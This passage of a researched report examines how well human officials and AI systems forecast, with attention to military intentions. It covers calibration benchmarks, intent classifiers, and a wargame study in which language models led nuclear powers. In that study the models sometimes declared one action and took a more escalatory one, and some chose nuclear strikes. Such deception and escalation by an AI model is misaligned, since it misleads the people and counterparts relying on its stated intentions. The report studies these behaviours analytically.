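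The average excess is about five points per question, far less than the 33-point gap at 90%, so it can explain only a small part of the officials' overconfidence. Friedman recommends estimating the chances of several explanations together instead of judging one alone. This would at least stop the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%.

### A two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested whether a short warning helps. He randomly chose 689 officials to read a briefing before the survey, and they took two minutes on average to read it. They learned that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the errors, and read that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

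The briefed officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. The difference is too consistent to be luck, but it is small. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% to every question, and the briefing closed only about 40% of the gap to that low standard.

The briefing worked mainly by making people more cautious. The briefed officials' answers were on average 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 in the other group, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this shift. There is little sign that they became better at recognising which answers were doubtful. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because each briefed official took only one survey, immediately after the briefing.

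A general shift towards caution helps only people who start out too confident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a longer commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of question about the populations of large cities. For the first kind, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. For the second, they judged whether one city was larger than another and said how sure they were.

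Across both tests, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges, which contained the right figure only about 56% of the time, and underconfident about the comparisons, where their confidence was about 12 points below their accuracy. The course made them less confident on both tasks, which improved their calibration on the ranges but made them even more underconfident on the comparisons. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) had already warned in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that telling analysts only to beware of overconfidence might push them into underconfidence.

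### Canadian forecasts that were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts that fifteen analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit made in their ordinary work between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts appeared in reports on the Middle East and Africa, and the unit gave them numerical probabilities in the internal version of each report. One forecast, a judgment about intentions, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

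Of the 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were underconfident, with probabilities that were on average about eight points too close to 50%. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers, whereas people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes think this underconfidence reflects a professional norm of caution.

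They left out forecasts that were too vague to score, such as those saying something "might" happen. Treating these as 50% forecasts would have raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still very good. They also left out about 20% of the forecasts with numbers because the outcomes were unclear, and including those would have made a similarly small difference.

It is hard to know how difficult the questions were. The analysts wrote their own forecasts, and many political events are easy to predict because little changes in six months. Mandel and Barnes did not report how well a simple rule, such as always predicting no change, would have scored. They did find that underconfidence was greatest on the hard questions, which is good evidence against the suggestion that easy questions caused it.

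*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about ten years of this research and again reports high accuracy and underconfidence. But it also reports that readers would lose a substantial part of that accuracy if they relied on their own interpretations of words such as "likely". The Canadian unit removed the numbers before it sent out its finished reports, so a minister or general could have received a well-judged forecast and still inferred the wrong probability from it.

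### Why the two results may differ

The officials in Friedman's survey had to judge statements about the whole world, whether or not they knew much about the subject, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they specialised in and could leave out questions they had no good way to answer. People who write surveys also tend to avoid obviously true or false statements, and may end up with many that surprise even well-informed readers. That alone could make the officials look more overconfident than they are in their daily work.

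The analysts also had more time than the officials, usually consulted other experts, and knew they might have to defend their forecasts to sceptical readers. Their managers reviewed each forecast. The officials answered alone and from intuition, with nothing at stake. Friedman accepts that an organisation may restrain its members' overconfidence and even overcorrect it.

Review cannot be the whole explanation, though. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study took quick quizzes without any review, yet were underconfident on one type of question and overconfident on the other. People's calibration seems to depend heavily on the task. Review also does not reliably prevent overconfidence, since several agencies approved the mistaken American estimates on Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2002. A group whose members already agree may become more confident after discussing the question.

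Other studies of official forecasts have produced mixed results. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US national intelligence estimates. The judgments were overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman also cites Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who studied 99 questions drawn from US intelligence reports and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

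Stastny and Lehner's study shows how hard it is to score forecasts made in words. Five analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities the text implied. These estimates had a Brier score of 0.252, about the same as always saying 50%. Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data in *Too soon to tell* and pointed out that the analysts had given their own forecasts just before reading each report, and that their estimates of what the report meant closely followed their own opinions. Their own forecasts scored 0.194, better than the ones they attributed to the reports. The poor score may therefore reflect the difficulty of interpreting the reports more than the judgment of the people who wrote them.

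A commander's judgment probably partly resembles both the Canadian forecasts and Friedman's survey answers. The staff's written estimate may have been reviewed for days, but the commander may read it in two minutes and form a view by intuition. Neither study followed a forecast from the analyst to the commander. An army that uses AI to replace some of the staff's analysis should compare the AI with reviewed forecasts like the Canadian ones. If a commander consults the software directly in a hurry, unaided intuition is the better comparison. In both cases, the people and the software need to answer the same questions, because an AI system that scores 0.15 on an easy set has not outperformed officials who scored 0.280 on a hard one.

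### From overconfidence to attack

In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment testing whether overconfident people are more likely to start a war. About 200 people played a networked computer wargame as leaders of fictional countries disputing newly discovered diamonds. Before playing, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. Actual ranks must average out to the middle, so the players are overconfident as a group if their average prediction is better than that.

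*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a game in which the men were overconfident about their chances but the women were not. More overconfident players were also more likely to attack their opponents.

The 2012 paper also describes a second experiment, with more realistic crises. In it, 130 men, mostly students, acted as US president in response to an airliner hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. In each crisis they chose to make concessions, negotiate or attack, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. They chose to attack in 34% of cases.

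More confident participants tended to choose more aggressive policies, but the link was weak. When two participants differed in both confidence and aggression, the more confident one was more aggressive about six times in ten. There was no clear link in the hijacking crisis alone. Nobody can know whether the policies would have worked, so the second experiment could measure confidence but not overconfidence.

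Neither experiment proves that confidence makes people attack. Someone who has already chosen to attack may exaggerate the chances of success to justify the choice. Political views could also influence both confidence and aggression, since Republicans showed more of each than Democrats. Confidence still predicted aggression after Johnson and colleagues controlled for how conservative the participants were, but the evidence was weaker when they controlled for party instead.

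The participants were also judging whether they would succeed, not what an enemy intended. Overconfidence about intentions could make a commander either more or less likely to use force. If the evidence supports a 60% chance of attack, a commander who believes the chance is 90% may strike first. One who is equally sure that the troops are only on exercise may call up the reserves too late, as Israel did in 1973.

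## How accurate and well calibrated AI forecasts are

The best AI systems of late 2026 are roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on public questions about world events. It is less clear how far to trust a particular figure, such as a 90% chance of attack, because researchers have measured calibration mostly on older models and in small tests. An enemy's secret plans are also harder to forecast than most of the events in these tests.

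### How a forecasting test works

The organisers of a forecasting test choose a question that nobody can answer yet, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by 1 March, and specify what will count as a yes. Forecasters submit probabilities by a deadline. Once the outcome is known, the organisers score each forecast, often with the Brier score.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 AI programs, or bots, competed on 297 questions about subjects from car deliveries to geopolitics. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

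Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers also run backtests, which use past events that happened after a model's training data ended. But a model with web access may find an article that gives away the answer. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, limited searches by date and used a second model to discard pages that revealed later events. A later audit still found a leakage rate of about 1.5%. When Murphy deliberately let the system see later pages, its score on one set of questions rose from about 84 to 91 out of 100.

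A small example shows how researchers calculate a system's calibration error. Suppose it makes 40 forecasts of attacks, at three levels of probability:

| Stated chance of attack | Forecasts | Attacks that followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5 (25%) | 5 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Here it is (20 × 5 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 30) / 40 = 12.5 points, usually written as 0.125. This average does not show the 30-point gap in the group that would worry a commander most. It also does not show whether the system underestimated the danger, as it slightly did in the first group, or overestimated it.

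Small tests make calibration error look larger than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 25 forecasts, five each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. That forecaster would still have an expected calibration error of about 0.15 on average, purely by chance, because the share of five events that happen is rarely very close to the stated probability.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

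The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events in armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites where a crowd's bets or votes produce a probability, usually called the price. For the human benchmark, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024.

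The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system had now ranked above them on market questions too. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity slightly later, in November 2026.

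Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters out irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

ForecastBench scores forecasts on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions in August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. In April the superforecasters had led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

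The superforecasters' ForecastBench index fell by almost five points although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traces the fall to how ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For each market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error to get an adjusted score. The superforecasters' adjusted scores average −0.0173, slightly better than the market. ForecastBench then adds the market's average squared error on all its questions, which was 0.0769 in August, to get 0.0596. The square root of that is 0.244, which gives an index of 75.6. As harder questions entered the pool, the market's average error rose and everyone's index fell. The adjusted scores are therefore a better guide than the published index to how a forecaster compares with the market. Cassi's average was −0.0220, slightly better than the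 superforecasters'.

A one-point lead is small enough to be luck. The institute's test found no significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. This doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate, but separate contests also suggest that AI isn't ahead.

The Metaculus tournaments compare a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters, and a score of zero means the two teams did equally well. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported a score of −0.26, which is not significantly different from zero. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

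*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was also leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI, on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded in November that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

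### The objections to ForecastBench

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the ForecastBench result means. A week after the institute's announcement, the company objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing constantly improving software with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and had little chance to update their answers, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better than individuals.

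Good Judgment also objected to the questions. Market questions are supposed to require judgment about unusual events, but the institute's examples included whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from databases. Good Judgment's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and they often want a probability for each of several outcomes instead of a yes or no.

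Its third objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters each market question's price from ten days before the deadline. The institute itself had found that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with these prices.

The institute does not seem to have answered *Not So Fast* directly, but in July it had already acknowledged the problem of the old human forecasts and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to be public yet. Good Judgment had pointed to the Metaculus contests as evidence that people were still well ahead of AI, but that lead has since almost disappeared.

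Dominus tested the copying objection by calculating the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed market price unchanged. That score was 70.93, about five points below both Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market significantly when tested alone. Copying therefore cannot fully explain Cassi's score, but it may explain much of weaker systems' performance. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

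Murphy's backtest better shows what AI can do without a market price. On market questions from late 2025, Murphy's system scored 85.2 when it could see the price, significantly better than the 81.5 for the price alone. Four other leading systems, including Cassi's, did not significantly beat the price. Without the price and a final statistical adjustment, Murphy's system scored 77.1, and without web search as well, it scored 68.7. AI can therefore forecast a good deal by itself, but it benefits greatly from news and other people's estimates.

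The evidence that AI matches human forecasters on public questions is strong, though a better human team might regain the lead. Good Judgment's objections are more serious for military use, because a commander who wants to know whether troops will cross a border next week usually has no liquid market to consult, and the answer isn't in a database.

### Are the probabilities well calibrated?

A high rank on ForecastBench is only indirect evidence of calibration. Under the Brier score formula given earlier, a forecaster whose probabilities are all 10 points too high scores only 0.1² = 0.01 worse, which is less than the 0.022 by which Cassi's system beat the market. A system that is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones could therefore rank near the top and still be noticeably overconfident.

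*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured calibration with a test called KalshiBench. Five language models without web access answered 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, about events settled in October and November 2025. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.395. GPT-5.2 reasoned at greatest length and had the largest error, so Nel concluded that extra reasoning made calibration worse.

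| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

The largest errors in the last column are probably overstated. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no and then give the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly stating its confidence in "no". The scoring would then have treated a 95% confident "no" as a 95% chance of "yes". If the event didn't happen, the penalty would be 0.95² = 0.90 instead of 0.05² = 0.0025. Three of the other models show a milder mismatch of the same kind, while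 Claude's answers look consistent.

The average confidence in the table avoids this problem because it measures how sure each model was of its answer, whether yes or no. By this measure all five models were overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. When the models were more than 90% sure, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. A commander who reads "Attack: no. Confidence: 95%" on a crowded screen could make the same mistake and take 95% as the probability of an attack.

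KalshiBench is also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models it compares come from different companies and differ in many other ways. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that more reasoning generally improved calibration. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Since the questions had known answers, the results may not carry over to forecasts.

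Calibration also seems to vary by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 25 questions in each of six subjects, all about events from the first seven months of 2025. On geopolitics, GPT-5's calibration error was 0.09 and Claude 3.7's was 0.12. On sports, their errors were 0.26 and 0.33.

GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.45 on geopolitics, but its scores are inconsistent. It reportedly chose the right answer 88% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of its probabilities were probably misread, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.2 in KalshiBench.

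With only 25 questions per subject, errors of 0.09 and 0.12 could come from perfectly calibrated models or from moderately overconfident ones. The result is encouraging for geopolitics, but it does not show that those models could be trusted in a crisis.

Karkar and Chopra then gave the models up to ten news extracts per question. GPT-5 improved on politics and finance, but its calibration error on geopolitics rose from 0.09 to 0.16, though this change could be due to chance. News can also mislead a model in individual cases. For example, one model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines that an increase was likely. It had treated talk of a government decision as evidence that the government would make the decision and carry it out in time.

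These poor results don't contradict the high ForecastBench rankings, because the tests differed. KalshiBench tested single models from late 2025 that answered from memory. The leading ForecastBench systems search for news, combine several forecasts and often see a market price. ForecastBench also has many easy questions. In about half of its market questions, the price is within five points of 0 or 100%, so a system that follows the price will seldom be confidently wrong. Good calibration seems possible with this approach, since adjusting the probabilities from Murphy's system to fit past outcomes made no significant difference to its score.

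Few tests have covered the newest models' forecasts of real events, but a recent study in mathematics shows that these models can still badly misjudge their own chances of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical problems that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model expected to resolve 62% of the 87 problems in the final set but resolved 10%, which is still a remarkable number of open problems. Its calibration error was 0.513.

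Selection probably made the overconfidence worse. A model that searches many problems for promising ones will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Similarly, software that scans a thousand places and reports the ten where an attack looks most likely could overestimate the chance of attack at those ten, even if its errors over the full thousand were balanced. Testing it on all thousand would not reveal how overconfident it is about the ten reported to the commander.

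### Classifiers of tactical intent

Chinese researchers have developed intention-recognition networks that work on a much smaller scale, labelling the intent of a single aircraft, ship or unit. Such a network receives measurements covering perhaps a minute of movement and divides 100% probability among a fixed list of intents, such as attack, reconnaissance, feint, retreat and perhaps jamming and escort.

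Real flights with known intentions are rare and often secret, so researchers rely on simulated ones. During training, the network predicts a flight's intent, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the label that experts or the simulator's script supplied. The algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to make the right label more likely next time. After training, the researchers test the network on flights they left out of the training data.

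The high accuracy they report may mainly show that the network has learned the experts' rules. If an expert labels every fast, low aircraft heading for a base as an attacker, the network can score well by finding the same pattern, even if no one has checked what a real pilot would intend. The test can be easier still if researchers cut each simulated flight into short pieces and put some in the training set and others in the test set, because the network is then tested on flights it was partly trained on.

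Feints are particularly hard to classify because they are meant to look like attacks. In a simulator, all feints may turn away at a similar distance, and the network can learn that distance. A real pilot who knows about the software can turn later. A pilot may also have orders to attack only if fired on, and the network's list of intents has no label for that. The network would also assign a military intent to an airliner that had strayed off course, unless the designers had included a "none of these" option.

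Even a network that is well calibrated in the simulator can be badly overconfident outside it. Suppose one in seven simulated aircraft is attacking, and the network correctly learns to give a certain kind of track a 90% chance of attack. The track raises the odds of attack from 1:6 to 9:1, multiplying them by 54. If only one in 100 aircraft near the real border is attacking, the same track raises the odds from 1:99 to 54:99, a chance of about 35%, but the network would still show 90%.

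A better test would use large exercises in which real pilots play the enemy and their orders are recorded. Researchers could train the network on some exercises and test it on others with different pilots, some of whom had been told to deceive it. They could then score its probabilities as well as its labels. Good results would still show only that software can recognise what one aircraft has been sent to do. Several attacking aircraft may be part of an invasion or of a raid meant to improve a bargaining position, and their flight paths could be the same in either case.

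### From public questions to a wartime estimate

A staff estimating an enemy's plans lacks much of the information that helps AI forecast public events. ForecastBench runs some of its own models with and without the market price. According to Dominus, they typically score 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. These models are simpler than the best systems, but their scores show how much a model's accuracy can depend on the judgment of a crowd of informed people. Few outsiders can have an informed view of a plan that only a dozen enemy officers know. A military system may instead have intercepted messages, which could be far more useful than news, but nobody has published a comparable test using secret intelligence.

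*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models in conditions closer to a real crisis, using the outbreak of the 2026 war with Iran. The models answered 42 questions about 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, with only the news available at each moment. They often reasoned well about military costs and deterrence, and were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among several governments. At first they tended to expect the war to be contained quickly, but they shifted towards predicting a longer conflict as reports came in. This was a small study of how models reason, without a large set of scored probabilities, but the models' weaker performance on political signals is consistent with the general difficulty of reading intentions.

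Public tests also rarely involve deception. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* experiment in which an AI system forecast the American central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. Like an order to attack, those decisions come from a small group of people, but central bankers usually want the public to anticipate them. An enemy commander wants to hide his plans, and could plant the kind of headlines that misled the model about tariffs.

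Rare events are hard to forecast, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system can warn of them. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether deaths in various conflicts were about to rise sharply. For Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, it answered no in all 120 cases. It was right 115 times, an accuracy of 96%, but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The model had only the country's name and the dates to go on, and today's systems are much stronger, but overall accuracy would be a poor measure of their ability to warn of rare events too.

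Events without precedent are even harder to forecast. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. That miss alone could be bad luck, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before, so they would also underestimate the chance of the first use of a new weapon or a sudden change of strategy.

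Finally, a commander wants a forecast in order to act on it, and the enemy reacts to those actions. A forecast of next month's share price or the hottest July, by contrast, seldom changes the outcome. The commander's useful question is therefore often conditional, such as whether the enemy will still attack if the reserves move to the river. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. In a real crisis, the commander either moves the reserves or doesn't, so nobody learns what the enemy would have done otherwise. Researchers can replay a simulated crisis both ways, but the results are informative only if the simulated enemy behaves enough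 like a real one.

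## Wargames in which language models predict an opponent

In a wargame, players make decisions that affect the course of a simulated conflict. When the players are language models, researchers can ask each one to predict its opponent's next move and check the prediction as soon as the turn ends. The opponent may also bluff, which is rare in public forecasting tests but common in a crisis.

Most studies of these games have examined whether language models escalate, that is, choose increasingly threatening or violent actions. For a commander who wants an estimate of an enemy's intentions, it matters more whether a model predicts its opponent accurately. Escalation doesn't show this, because a model could correctly foresee an attack and launch a nuclear strike to prevent it, or stay peaceful because it wrongly expected its opponent to stay peaceful too.

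### The rules of Payne's tournament

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, provides the main evidence on how well models predict their opponents. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had far more nuclear warheads and the other a much larger army. The scenarios included a border dispute watched by wavering allies, a race for rare minerals and a feared first strike. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, when the side holding more territory would win.

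Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, the model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. In the forecast step, it named the one action it expected from its opponent, explained why, and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. In the decision step, it publicly declared what it intended to do, which Payne calls a signal, and then chose an action that could differ from the signal. Both players moved at once, so neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. Each could see its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, along with a fading record of the opponent's worst deceptions.

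The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models didn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities was 1,000.

Payne also added accidents. Whenever a player chose an action at 125 or above, where nuclear threats begin, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that player knew the escalation was unintended. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, and models took each other's accidents for deliberate aggression.

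Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. Assuming that a move was deliberate was often reasonable, though. Claude exceeded its signals in 60% to 70% of its actions at 200 points or above. Suppose that out of 100 such actions, 60 exceed the signal deliberately and 10 do so by accident. A player who sees Claude go further than it announced should then put the chance of an accident at 10 in 70, or about 14%, so being certain that the move was deliberate would be overconfident.

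### How accurate the forecasts were

Payne measured each error as the number of points between the action a model predicted and the one its opponent took.

| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

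GPT-5.2 tended to predict less aggression than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted more. Claude's bias was close to zero because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. When Claude guessed too low, it missed by 172 points on average, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how often each model guessed too low. Low guesses contributed 70 of the 97 points in GPT-5.2's average error (half the sum of that error and its 43-point bias). Those guesses were 135 points too low on average, so they made up about 52% of its forecasts (70/135). The same calculation gives about 23% for Claude and 26% for Gemini. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents about twice as often as the other two, though usually by less.

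The last column of the table matters most for warning. An error of 200 points is equivalent to expecting a nuclear test and instead suffering a nuclear strike on a military target. Errors at least this large occurred in about 31 of GPT-5.2's forecasts, 14 of Gemini's and 11 of Claude's.

Payne's main text reports the average errors for the games without deadlines, but an appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, because it counts about 650 forecasts, and two players over 329 turns would make 658. If so, Payne gives no separate score for the deadline games, where he argues the forecasts failed worst. His evidence for that claim consists of individual games.

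### A model that named the danger and lost

The clearest example is a game between Claude and GPT-5.2 with a 12-turn limit. By turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points of territory and needed 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made nuclear threats without carrying them out. Claude inferred that something was holding its opponent back, but added that "desperation may override those constraints" and predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's major cities, which scores 850, and won the game.

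The deadline changed GPT-5.2's incentives. In games without one, it mostly showed restraint, since there was always another turn in which to recover, and it lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, a player that is behind near the end has little to lose by escalating. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and won six. An opponent that judged it by its past behaviour would have wrongly expected restraint, much as Israeli analysts did after Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting before 2023.

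Payne concludes that the models could recognise a danger but failed to include it in their forecasts. That may not follow from the games, because Payne asked for a single action. If Claude thought there was a 60% chance of a nuclear demonstration and a 40% chance of a threat to its cities, the demonstration was the correct answer. A commander would also have needed to know about the 40% chance. Given only a rating of "low confidence", the commander might have suspected another move, but would not have known which one to fear or how likely it was.

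The quotation about desperation is also weaker evidence than it looks. The models wrote about 780,000 words during the tournament, or nearly 1,200 per player per turn. A model that writes that much will mention most dangers at some point, including many that never materialise. To test whether these remarks predicted sudden escalation, a researcher would have to count how often it followed them and how often it didn't.

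Two games between Gemini and GPT-5.2 are less clear. On the last turn of one, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war, and GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. In the other, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat against its forces, and GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike. Both forecasts were at least 600 points below the action GPT-5.2 chose. An accident then raised each action to full nuclear war, and Payne's notes on these games compare Gemini's forecasts with that result. By that standard, a forecast that exactly matched GPT-5.2's intended action in the first game would still have been 275 points too low.

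Accidents may explain some of the other large errors. If a player chose to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), an accident of three steps would turn this into a nuclear strike (450). An opponent's forecast that correctly predicted the player's choice would then be 275 points too low. The tournament had 46 accidents and about 56 severe underestimates. Scoring each forecast against both the chosen action and the final one would show how many of these underestimates were due to accidents rather than misread intentions.

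### What the error scores leave out

Payne's scale is unevenly spaced. Most conventional steps are 10 points apart, while some nuclear steps are 150 apart. Comprehensive economic sanctions score 30 and a full-scale invasion scores 80, so a model that predicted sanctions before an invasion would be off by 50 points. Payne's table labels errors of that size "exact", though a commander watching troops at a border would call the forecast a complete failure. Yet mistaking one kind of nuclear attack for a slightly larger one can produce an error of 150 points. The models were not given these numbers, so they could not have adjusted their forecasts to get a low score.

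An average error also means little without a simple rule to compare it with, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. Suppose an opponent launches the same conventional offensive, at 80 points, for ten turns and then threatens to destroy cities, at 850. The rule would be exactly right nine times and 770 points too low once, for an average error of 77. That is better than Claude's 85, even though the rule can never predict a change. Payne does not report how such a rule would have done in the actual games, so the averages cannot show that the models understood their opponents rather than just expecting them to repeat their moves.

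The ranking of the models has a similar problem because they faced different opponents. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went above 125. That game supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts, and it is hard to make a large error against an opponent that cautious. Gemini had no such game, and the two models met only once without a deadline. Forecasts within a game also depend on each other, since a model that misjudges its opponent on turn 5 will probably do so again on turn 6. The tournament's 650 forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than 650 independent forecasts would.

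Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the others. In one of the deadline scenarios, the players were told that the side striking first would probably survive, which could make a model escalate even without a deadline.

Payne never compares the models' confidence ratings with their accuracy, which is the greatest gap for a study of overconfidence. He quotes perceptive remarks, such as GPT-5.2's comment that it could "calibrate uncertainty" but had not become better at predicting. Such remarks do not show that its high-confidence forecasts were more accurate than its low-confidence ones. Payne recorded the ratings and has published the results of the games online, so other researchers could check whether confidence rose with accuracy. They could not measure calibration in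 the strict sense, because "high", "medium" and "low" have no agreed probabilities.

A better version of the tournament would ask each model for the probability of each possible action. Researchers could then calculate a Brier score and compare it with the score of a rule that predicts from the opponent's past moves. They should also include human opponents. A language model may be easier than a person for another model to predict because the two models learned from much the same books and websites, or harder because models can be erratic in ways that people are not.

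Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tournament with newer models. The three models Payne tested are well behind the best models of late 2026, which match leading human forecasters on public questions. Newer models may also predict opponents better, but accurate forecasts of elections and share prices cannot establish that.

### Games with a known right answer

A model can win a game without understanding its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Each round, both players choose one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some of the opponents were programs that tried to predict the language model's choices and adjusted as they learned. Because the researchers knew how each program worked, they could look up its prediction of the model's next choice and the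 probability that the program would pick each option.

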